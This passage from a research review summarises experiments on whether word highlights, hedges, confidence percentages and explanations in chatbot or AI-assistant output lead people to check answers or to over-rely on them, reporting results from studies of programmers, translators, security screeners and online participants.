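People found both kinds of explanation more helpful than the repeated verdict, but their decisions hardly changed. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used wrong verdicts, in confidence or in subjective reliance. The researchers measured subjective reliance with ten questions about trust and willingness to depend on the system. The published test result for this measure seems to have a misplaced decimal point, but it shows no effect with or without the correction. The experiment was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but it could have missed small ones.

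Explanations of certainty also had little chance to improve decisions in this experiment. The researchers balanced the claims so that half of the verdicts with certainty above 50% were right, as were half of those with certainty below 50%. High certainty therefore did not indicate that a verdict was right, and understanding its sources would not necessarily help people choose which verdicts to use. Explanations might help more when the certainty score is informative.

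Explanations reduced checking. The share of people who opened all the evidence fell by more than 25 percentage points, whether the explanation was about the verdict or the certainty. Link clicks also fell with the step-level diagram in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, and over-reliance did not rise measurably in either experiment. The explanations quoted or summarised the evidence, so people who read them had already seen part of what they would have opened.

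Most people still checked a great deal. All but three of the 208 participants opened some evidence, probably because it was one click away on the same page. When participants said they had used the evidence, they followed the model 50% of the time, compared with 64% when they had not. They were also slightly more confident when they had used it (5.82 against 5.62). The lower agreement does not show that using the evidence improved their decisions, because people chose when to use it, perhaps when a verdict looked suspicious, and the analysis doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

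### A unit that people can look up

These studies suggest marking the smallest piece of text that makes sense to look up by itself. This is often a phrase, such as a date together with the event it refers to. A single word may be too small, as with "musical" and "comedy", and even a phrase can mislead if it leaves out a "not". A sentence may be too large. One U-Lens participant found three things to check in a sentence about legal work: the city, the law firm and whether there had been one firm or several. When two statements contradict each other, it makes sense to mark them as a pair.

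The number of marks probably matters as much as how much text each one covers. People rated ten marked terms in a short answer favorably, but not 17 or 39. A long answer may therefore need a ranked list or a limit on the number of marks, along with a reminder that unmarked text can also be wrong.

The evidence for this advice is indirect. Do and colleagues varied the unit of the uncertainty signal but did not measure whether people checked the answers. Mei and colleagues did measure checking, but their conditions differed in much more than the unit. The experiment on explanations did not compare units.

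Marked phrases could be popular because they help people find errors faster or because they make people feel that they have less to check. Either could make a display seem easy to use, so ratings alone can't show whether it helps people check answers. In the experiment on explanations, people gave higher ratings to the displays that led them to open less evidence, and they did not make measurably better decisions.

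A direct test would use one set of scores to produce ranked lists of words, phrases or sentences, and give everyone the same number of checks. Researchers could then count the errors people found and corrected, including errors in text the list left out.

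## Experiments on highlighting doubtful words

Whether it helps to shade doubtful words depends on what the marks mean and on what readers assume about the words left unmarked.

### A standing disclaimer against marked words

Bo and colleagues gave 400 American online workers two difficult reasoning questions from the law school admission test (LSAT) and two tasks that involved estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a photographed jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers made the advice on the LSAT questions right half the time, regardless of what GPT-4o would normally have said.

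One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a standing disclaimer. A third group saw the advice with improbable words highlighted, in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if between 37% and 61%. The last group saw advice that never stated its answer, so they had to work out which option it supported or do the final step of the calculation.

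The researchers used three measures of reliance, counting only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice:

- Relative LLM reliance is the share of helpful advice that people followed.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of unhelpful advice that people rejected in favour of their own answer.
- The appropriate reliance ratio is the rate of following helpful advice divided by the rate of following unhelpful advice. At a ratio of 1, people follow both equally often.

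Advice counts as unhelpful if it would not improve the person's answer. So someone who swaps one wrong LSAT answer for another has over-relied, even though their score stays the same.

People can also partly follow an estimate. If someone first guesses 300, sees advice of 500 and settles on 400, they have moved half the distance. The researchers calculated each measure with three definitions of following: moving more than 1%, more than 50% or more than 99% of the distance towards the advice. An asterisk marks a significant difference from plain advice.

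| Task | Measure | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Marked words | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | LLM reliance | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| | Self-reliance | 44% | 56% | 62%* | 63%* |
| | Ratio | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Estimate, any move | LLM reliance | 91% | 91% | 93% | 67%* |
| | Self-reliance | 15% | 22% | 23% | 43%* |
| | Ratio | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Estimate, over halfway | LLM reliance | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
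| | Self-reliance | 39% | 47% | 42% | 55%* |
| | Ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Estimate, almost all the way | LLM reliance | 47% | 39% | 30%* | 34% |
| | Self-reliance | 68% | 79%* | 77% | 67% |
| | Ratio | 1.45 | 1.91 | 1.34 | 1.03 |

Bo and colleagues conclude that highlighting had the least effect on reliance of the three changes, but on the LSAT questions this is true only of the ratio. Highlighting cut the rate at which people followed unhelpful advice from 56% to 38%, a bigger drop than the disclaimer produced. People also followed less of the helpful advice, so they seem to have become more cautious in general, though that drop, from 66% to 52%, was not significant. The gap between the two rates, which shows how well people told helpful advice from unhelpful, was 14 percentage points with highlighting and 10 with plain advice.

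With the disclaimer, the gap was 27 points. This is surprising, because the disclaimer was the same whether the advice was right or wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the question, which can expose a bad argument on the LSAT but does little to help someone estimate how many beans are hidden inside a jar. That would explain why the disclaimer improved the ratio on only one task. The improvement could also be due to chance, since it was the only significant result among the table's 12 comparisons of ratios with plain advice, and neither of the two rates behind it changed significantly by itself. Accuracy after advice did not differ significantly between the groups on either task.

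Highlighting also had drawbacks. On the LSAT questions, people who saw highlights gained more confidence when they made the wrong choice about the advice than when they made the right one. They also spent longer on the advice than people who saw it without highlights, and rated it less accurate and less helpful.

In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, by contrast, word-level shading made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Several differences in design could explain this. Bo and colleagues had people commit to an answer before seeing advice, and reminded them on every page what the colours meant. They also asked people not to consult outside sources, so people could respond to a red word only by thinking harder or by trusting the advice less. Within each experiment, marking words shifted acceptance of good and bad advice in the same direction, and accuracy did not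 improve.

### Marking the code that programmers will probably change

Improbable words are often correct, so the problem may be what the highlights measured. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this with 30 programmers at a large American technology company. Each programmer did three short Python tasks, with up to ten minutes per task, starting from flawed code written by Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022. One task had no highlights, one had highlights on low-probability tokens, and one had them on tokens that a programmer would probably edit.

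To find out which tokens programmers would edit, the researchers had already asked other programmers to repair the same code. Six people worked on each task, and the "edit model" highlighted every token that at least four of them had changed.

One task was to write a number in base 7. Codex's code was nearly right but added an extra "0" to every result. The edit model highlighted only that "0". The probability-based display highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where Codex could have continued in several ways.

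| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tasks that hit the ten-minute limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

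Programmers worked significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when low-probability tokens were. They were also faster with likely edits highlighted than with no highlights, but this difference was only marginally significant, and the time limit probably hid part of it. Programmers also typed less new code with likely edits highlighted than with no highlights. The share of tests passed did not differ significantly between the displays. Highlighting low-probability tokens had no measurable benefit over showing plain code.

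Highlighting the tokens chosen by the edit model also changed what people did. Programmers left 35.3% of those tokens unchanged when they were highlighted, compared with 53.5% when they were not. Highlighting low-probability tokens barely affected behaviour, with 73.9% left unchanged when highlighted and 76.8% when not. One participant called the low-probability highlights "noise" and ignored them.

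Both displays marked single tokens, and the researchers set the thresholds so that each marked about the same amount of code (205 and 203 characters across the three tasks). Unit size therefore can't explain why one display helped and the other did not. Users want to know which code they will probably have to change. A high chance of an edit indicates this, while a low token probability means only that the model could have written something else.

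The edit model had a large advantage, though, because people had already repaired the exact code it marked. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to new code, so it would make more mistakes. It would also learn only from errors that programmers notice, so it could miss the most deceptive ones. The study therefore shows that good word-level marks can help, but not that a developer can produce them. Later tests of probability-based highlighting by Bo and colleagues and by Villavicencio and colleagues also found no accuracy benefit.

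After the tasks, the researchers showed participants a mock-up with a single score for all the code. Most disliked it because it didn't help them find errors, and one said they would probably discard low-scoring code altogether. But some also found token-level marks distracting, and suggested marking lines or blocks that each do one job. Similarly, the IBM employees in the study by Do and colleagues preferred phrases to single terms.

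### Professional translators

Translators who correct machine translations read every sentence with the original beside it, so checking a highlighted word takes them little effort. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied 42 professionals translating from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main task, 24 of them corrected a specialised translation model's versions of the same social media posts and biomedical abstracts. The other 18 helped prepare the highlights or judged the results.

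The researchers compared unmarked text with three kinds of word-level highlights, assigning three translators per language to each condition:

- Human-made highlights marked words that at least two of three other translators had changed.
- A detector trained on human error annotations chose the words in another condition.
- Uncertainty highlights came from the translation model itself. The researchers ran it ten times with parts of the network randomly switched off, and marked words whose probabilities varied most.

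They also planted 13 serious errors, such as a deleted "no" or two swapped numbers. Afterwards, other translators counted the errors left in a sample of the corrected text.

| | No highlights | Human-made | Trained detector | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text edited, Italian | 5% | 12% | 16% | 13% |
| Text edited, Dutch | 14% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Planted errors corrected, both languages | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
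| Major errors left, Italian | 19 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
| Major errors left, Dutch | 24 | 32 | 30 | 18 |

Translators corrected more of the planted errors with every kind of highlight than with none. The uncertainty highlights marked all 13 errors in both languages, while the trained detector marked about 62%. Translators corrected 60% of the errors in each case, so they left 40% uncorrected even when every error was marked.

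The Italian translators with uncertainty highlights edited more than twice as much text as those without highlights, but left more than twice as many major errors. Judged by remaining errors, human-made highlights gave by far the best result in Italian and the worst in Dutch. Each group had three people, so individual habits could explain much of this. The researchers also found that speed depended more on the translator than on the highlights. Of the translators who had highlights, two-thirds worked more slowly with them on biomedical texts than they later did without them, and two-thirds worked faster with them on social media posts.

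Most translators said the highlights had neither influenced their edits nor helped them find errors they would have missed without them, although the results on planted errors suggest otherwise. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Even the human-made highlights convinced only one translator. Sarti and colleagues conclude that improving the highlights' accuracy may not be enough to make them useful in professional work, and suggest pairing them with proposed corrections. The programmers similarly complained that a highlight did not show whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the line.

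### Reading unmarked text as safe

Highlighting some words can also affect how people judge the rest. In the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, several programmers assumed that unmarked code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted".

Researchers who study news warnings call this the implied truth effect. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that attaching warnings to some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. This included false stories that fact-checkers had not reached, which readers treated as validated, according to an earlier version of the paper. David Rand, a co-author, told MIT News that a warning on some content leads people to think the rest "might have been checked and verified".

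The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because a headline without a warning may not have been checked, whereas a word-level display usually scores every word. Unmarked words are somewhat safer, but how much safer depends on the detector. In the earlier example based on detection rates from Obeso and colleagues, token-based marks lower the risk of error in unmarked names and dates only from 10% to 8%, while the best probe lowers it to 3.6%.

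Direct evidence that marks make people neglect the rest of a text is mixed. When the edit model marked some tokens, programmers left 87.1% of the unmarked ones unchanged. Without highlights, they left 79.3% of all tokens unchanged. These figures are not directly comparable, because the unmarked tokens needed fewer changes. The published averages imply that the edit model marked about 23% of tokens, and that programmers without highlights also left about 87% of the other tokens unchanged. So there is no sign that highlighting made programmers less careful with unmarked tokens. This calculation is rough, because the averages mix three tasks of different lengths.

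Sarti and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they measured how much translators who saw no highlights edited the same stretches of text. The table gives the share of unmarked text that translators edited in the social media posts.

| Text left unmarked by | Dutch, highlights shown | Dutch, no highlights | Italian, highlights shown | Italian, no highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made highlights | 7% | 15% | 13% | 4% |
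| Trained detector | 8% | 17% | 18% | 6% |
| Model uncertainty | 11% | 17% | 14% | 7% |

When they could see highlights, the Dutch translators edited unmarked text less, which is consistent with the implied truth effect, but the Italian translators edited it more. The same split appeared in the biomedical abstracts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may partly explain it. But the translators without highlights also differed greatly by language. The Italians edited 5% of the text overall and the Dutch 14%, and each of those groups had only three people. The whole pattern could have arisen because those three Italians happened to edit unusually little and those three Dutch translators unusually much.

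Some translators who found errors that the highlights had missed began ignoring the highlights and checking every sentence. People may therefore stop assuming that unmarked text is correct once they notice an error in it. Noticing one is easier for a translator with the original text on screen than for a chatbot user who never learns which answers were wrong.

Omissions are a harder problem, because a display can't shade a word that isn't there. In the base 7 task, removing the highlighted "0" made the code pass the provided tests, but it still failed in one special case. Three of the nine programmers who saw edit-model highlights on this task submitted code with that error, compared with two of the 11 who saw no highlights. These numbers are too small to show that the highlights caused the mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking the margin where something may be missing.

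### Marks in the wrong place

People can also miss an error because a mark draws their attention to something else. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with airport security screeners, who looked for bombs, guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around anything it classified as a bomb. It found 75% of the bombs and gave false alarms on 7% of the bags without bombs.

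The final analysis included 99 screeners in three groups, which differed only in which bags had false alarms. In one group, all the false alarms were on harmless bags. In another, they were all on bags that contained a gun or knife somewhere outside the frame, an error the researchers call a miscue. The third group had an equal mix of both. Screeners had 15 seconds per bag.

Both groups that saw miscues missed more knives than the group that did not, by about eight percentage points. In the group where every false alarm was a miscue, half of the knife images had a misplaced frame, so if those frames caused the whole difference, they lowered detection on those images by about 16 points. The mixed group saw half as many miscues but did no better, perhaps because a false alarm was a less reliable hint that something else was in the bag. Guns are easier to see. The miscue-only group did not miss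 significantly more of them than the group without miscues, but the mixed group did.

The screeners were trained professionals who knew that the system looked only for explosives, and the researchers had warned them that a gun or knife might be elsewhere in the image. They recognised many of the miscues but still missed more knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a misplaced frame may lead people to stop searching too early. They recommend sending every bag with an alarm for a second search, regardless of how the screener judges the frame.

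Searching an X-ray image for 15 seconds is different from reading an answer, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with text. Still, if a chatbot shades the correct approval year of a medicine, a user might look it up, find it confirmed and move on without noticing that the dose is wrong. A display with a poor detector would often create this risk. U-Lens users would seldom have faced it, because they made nearly all their checks on real errors.

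### Highlights that mark supporting facts

Colour on single words or phrases can also reassure people when it marks support instead of doubt. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had LLMs highlight the key facts in a question and again where they appeared in the reasoning. These highlights show where the reasoning uses information from the question, which should make it easier to follow, but they don't signal uncertainty.

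The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Each student had up to two minutes for each of ten answers. Some saw the highlights, while others saw the same text without them. Half the answers in the pool were right.

| | Highlighted facts | No highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer (seconds) | 47.26 | 62.38 |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.48% | 78.82% |
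| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.83% | 72.21% |

Students who saw highlights were about a quarter faster and slightly better at recognising right answers, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without highlights. Results varied widely between students. If the two groups were about the same size, the increase in accepted wrong answers is probably real, but the smaller improvement on right answers could be due to chance.

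Nguyen and colleagues argue that the highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because LLMs are usually right. On their figures, this holds when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it were right on 900 of 1,000 questions, people with highlights would reject about 140 right answers instead of 191, but accept 45 wrong answers instead of 28. That is 51 fewer mistakes of one kind and 17 more of the other, so the highlights would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it easily could be for a medicine dose.

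A highlighted fact can be accurate even when the reasoning step that uses it is wrong. The students may have taken the highlighted links to the question as a sign that the reasoning was sound, much as the step-level diagram of scored arguments may have looked like a finished check. A designer who uses colour for both supporting facts and doubtful words would need to make the difference obvious, because readers who confused the two would check the wrong parts.

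## Experiments and surveys on one signal for the whole answer

A signal for the whole answer leaves no unmarked text that readers might wrongly assume is correct, but it can't show which claim to look up. Someone who sees a low score can check the answer or just trust it less, which takes no effort. If people mostly trust answers less instead of checking them, they will reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

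### Hedges on medical answers

In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 404 online workers in the United States, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). Participants answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Villavicencio and colleagues later used a very similar setup.

Three groups saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links to sources. Half of the answers were wrong. The first group saw no hedges. In the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group saw no AI answers.

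The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Any gain in accuracy therefore had to come from how people reacted to the hedges.

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group without hedges.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
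| Accuracy of final answers | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Named the links as a basis for the answer | 74.7% | 85.5% | 81.7% | – |
| Named their own search as a basis | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9%* |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
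| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57* |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by six percentage points and raised accuracy by nine. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The two groups with hedges did not differ significantly on any measure except willingness to use the system. Within each group, agreement fell more from unhedged to hedged answers when the hedge was impersonal (84.7% to 70.9%) than when it was in the first person (79.5% to 73.4%, not a significant change).

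Much of the accuracy gain also came from answers that had no hedge. People in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of questions with hedged answers and 73.6% of questions with unhedged ones. Both rates are well above the 63.9% in the group that never saw a hedge, although the figures come from separate statistical models and are only roughly comparable. Seeing occasional hedges may have made people warier of all the system's answers, as a standing disclaimer might.

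### Did the hedges lead people to check?

The groups that saw hedges did not click links or search significantly more than the group that did not. But within the first-person group, people named their own search as a basis for 23.0% of their answers when the AI's answer was not hedged and 34.1% when it was. In the impersonal group, the rise from 19.2% to 26.9% was not significant, though people spent longer on questions with hedged answers (2.23 minutes against 1.84).

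These search figures are self-reports, and the logged link clicks do not show the same pattern. In the first-person group, estimated clicks were slightly lower on hedged answers (9.9% against 14.3%), but the difference was not significant. Logs and self-reports also differed across the three groups with AI answers, where people clicked a link on 31% to 35% of questions but named the links as a basis for 64% to 72% of their answers. These are raw shares, while the table gives estimates from a statistical model. One participant assumed that the AI was right whenever a link's title gave the same answer.

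How participants interpreted the hedges helps explain why some of them did not check. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to settle the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Only five said the hedge was there to encourage them to check. A few thought it was meant to avoid liability or make the system seem more human, and someone who reads a hedge that way has little reason to check one answer more than another.

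The group without AI had the highest accuracy and took the least time. On questions the AI got wrong, they were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw the wrong answer without hedges. The best result on hedged wrong answers was 52.0%, so hedges only partly made up for seeing a wrong answer. The AI was wrong half the time, so these results don't mean that people would be better off without a more accurate chatbot.

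### Later work on hedges

Hedges seemed to have a much larger effect on checking in a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. Participants pressed a "View Source" button on 70% of questions when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and on 30% when it did not. However, only six people took part, and the published acceptance rates are strange. They imply that people who skipped the source accepted nearly all the answers with an irrelevant source but only about 62% of those with a relevant one.

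The whole-answer percentage that Villavicencio and colleagues tested did not change agreement or raise accuracy, unlike the first-person hedges. This could be because it was a number instead of a phrase, or because their participants already searched far more, which left less room for a signal to increase checking. They reported searching on about half of the questions, whereas the group without hedges in the earlier experiment based only 19% of its answers on a search.

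*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 2025 follow-up by Kim and other colleagues, which tested explanations and sources instead of hedges. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People over-relied less when the answer gave sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. A long, fluent explanation may therefore weaken the effect of a hedge placed before it.

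The same hedge can have very different effects in different settings. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people relied on an answer after each of several dozen opening phrases. People relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's". The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gaps between similar phrases are imprecise. But the gap between 4% in the trivia task and the roughly 73% agreement with hedged medical answers is far too large to be chance. The medical answers had a detailed explanation and links after the hedge.

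Microsoft has since included first-person hedges in its design guidance, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" and "I am 60% confident that". Microsoft also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

### What models know and what people think they know

Kim and colleagues showed that people react to hedges that contain no information. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked how much people would gain from hedges that match the model's own confidence.

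First, 122 people read a model's ordinary explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The table compares how well these estimates and the model's internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC.

| Model and questions | Model's probability | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
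| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than chance, although the models had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging the answers.

The researchers then gave 179 other people answers that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Their confidence in an answer followed the wording closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

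Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of well-matched hedges by keeping only the cases in which the hedging phrase happened to fit the model's internal probability. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than estimates based on ordinary explanations.

However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They had learned when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to correct it. Outside sources could have supplied the missing knowledge, so a whole-answer signal may not help much unless people are able to look things up and actually do so.

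All three models are now old, and the gap may differ for current ones. Some newer models state high confidence on almost every answer, as GPT-5.6-sol did in the test described earlier, so phrases matched to those scores would all sound alike.

### Medium uncertainty and the meaning of hedges

Xu, Song and Lee (2025) tested different levels of expressed uncertainty on 156 people who played Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice from a simulated LLM. Medium uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than high or low uncertainty, regardless of how accurate the advice was.

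This is a reason to be cautious about using trust ratings to choose how much a model should hedge. If medium uncertainty produces the most trust even when the advice is poor, people are responding to the advice's tone as well as its reliability. The game also gives players no source to look up, so we can't tell from the result which level of doubt would prompt the most checking.

Users may also misread the hedges a chatbot chooses for itself. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found people as a group broadly agree on what phrases such as "probably" mean. But *“Very Likely” Means “Uncertain”?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs use such phrases differently from people, although the phrases still contain some information about whether an answer is right. A developer who wants users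 to read a hedge correctly may therefore have to choose the phrase based on a tested score instead of leaving the choice to the model.

### How people interpret "confidence"

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed read percentages in several ways, although numbers look more exact than phrases. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

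These readings lead to different behaviour. If a chatbot marks an answer 85%, a user who thinks 85% of it is correct might look for the errors in the rest, while a user who thinks the chatbot has verified the answer won't check it. A better-calibrated score would not fix this misunderstanding. Several interviewees wanted the display to show what the score was based on.

Most of the eight interviewees preferred percentages to labels. They often considered "high confidence" sufficient for simple questions with clear answers, but wanted a number for complicated questions and ones with serious consequences. One said of a medicine, "I would want it to be 100%", though an honest score could rarely be that high. The same person suggested bolding the doubtful parts of an answer and asking users to fact-check them, which would be a finer-grained signal.

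Interviewees said that high confidence in a wrong answer would put them off using the chatbot, while low confidence in a right answer was confusing but acceptable. They were all under 30 and were reacting to mock-ups, so their preferences may not match what they or older people would do in practice.

### How people decide what to check

In Warren and colleagues' May 2025 survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, the most common ways of checking answers were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had written. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common.

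People most often said they checked to make sure information was accurate for their own use (58.5%) or before they shared it (52.2%), and 38.9% said they checked when the subject was important or the stakes were high. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they checked only when something seemed obviously false.

Respondents also rated how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident. For health, 79% considered this important, as did 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial planning, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for role-playing and games. People say they want warnings most where errors would do the most harm, which fits the cost-benefit theory of checking. But the survey recorded only what people said, without showing them a particular answer.

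### Why effects vanished once people knew the answer

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot conversation. The conversation was about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure medicine, and the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. For example, the wrong plant answer recommended watering every day.

People saw one of six displays:

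- no signal
- a "high" or "low" confidence label
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach" or a warning that few sources did

The researchers varied the confidence level independently of whether the answer was right. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about as little (3.77 against 3.62), so a confidence signal that carried no information about correctness affected their judgement about as much as the content of the answer did.

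The format made little difference. Before people learned whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot most with the plain label and least with the percentage, but the gap was only 0.13 standard deviations, which is too small to favour words over numbers. This order is the opposite of what most interviewees said they preferred. The displays often did no better or worse than no signal.

The researchers then told people whether the answer was right and asked them to rate their trust again. The differences between displays were no longer significant, while trust in right and wrong answers now differed by almost two standard deviations. This is unsurprising, because people don't need a confidence signal to judge whether an answer is right once they have been told. Chatbot users are seldom told, so a signal could still affect their decisions.

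Trust fell more after high-confidence answers (0.57 points on average) than after low-confidence ones (0.41), partly because people trusted the high-confidence answers more to begin with. But Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell most sharply after confident errors, as the interviewees had predicted, although this extra effect was very small.

People trusted medical answers less than answers on other topics, whichever display they saw. The researchers suggest that confidence signals were also less effective for medical questions, but the signals' effect on perceived accuracy did not vary significantly by topic. Participants saw screenshots they could not click on and had no decision to make. The experiment therefore measured only opinions and can't show whether any display would have led people to check the answers.

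### Probabilities against written explanations

A probability and an explanation may help people catch errors in different ways, even when they can't look anything up. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared the two among 100 students who solved visual puzzles by choosing which of eight images completed a pattern, and 80 who answered LSAT questions.

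Each group had 20 people, and each person answered ten questions. The AI was right on six and wrong on four. The table shows how often people accepted its right answers and how often they recovered from its errors by rejecting a wrong answer and choosing the correct one.

| Task | Display | Accepted right answers | Recovered from errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
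| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people recovered from about 30 out of 80 errors with probabilities, compared with 13 with explanations. But neither recovery (*p* = .055) nor accuracy differed significantly across the four AI displays tested.

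The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the display. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a model trained on these puzzles, so people faced different errors. The display showed a probability for every option, not just for the AI's answer, so someone who doubted the top choice could switch to the runner-up, which a single confidence score would not have revealed.

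The result was reversed on the LSAT questions. Written explanations led to significantly higher accuracy than any other display, and people who saw probabilities did about as well as those who saw only the answer. ChatGPT-5, which produced both the probabilities and the explanations for this task, often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. People therefore got little help from the probabilities in finding errors, but they could examine the reasoning in a written explanation for faults. Explanations also had the highest recovery rate, but the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

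People didn't make full use of the puzzle probabilities. Cohen and colleagues took the responses of the group that saw the probabilities and applied a simple rule, using the AI's answer when its top option was far enough ahead of the runner-up in probability and the person's answer otherwise. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

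An explanation can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In a separate experiment with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy on the puzzles from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but raised the students' confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

### More checking or less acceptance?

There is stronger evidence that whole-answer signals lower people's belief in an answer than that they lead people to check it. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues, and Warren and colleagues, people had less confidence in hedged or low-confidence answers. In the Codenames game, however, players trusted advice with medium uncertainty more than advice with low uncertainty. The best evidence for more checking is that people reported searching more when answers had first-person hedges, but no similar rise appeared in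 the link logs. Whole-answer signals may also lower people's confidence in their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that users' confidence in their own judgement moves towards the AI's stated confidence, and people who saw hedged medical answers were less sure of their own answers.

When people accept fewer of a model's answers, they also reject some right ones. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues gives the best estimate of this effect.

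| | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person: right answers accepted | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person: wrong answers rejected | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal: right answers accepted | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal: wrong answers rejected | 32.8% | 48.0% |

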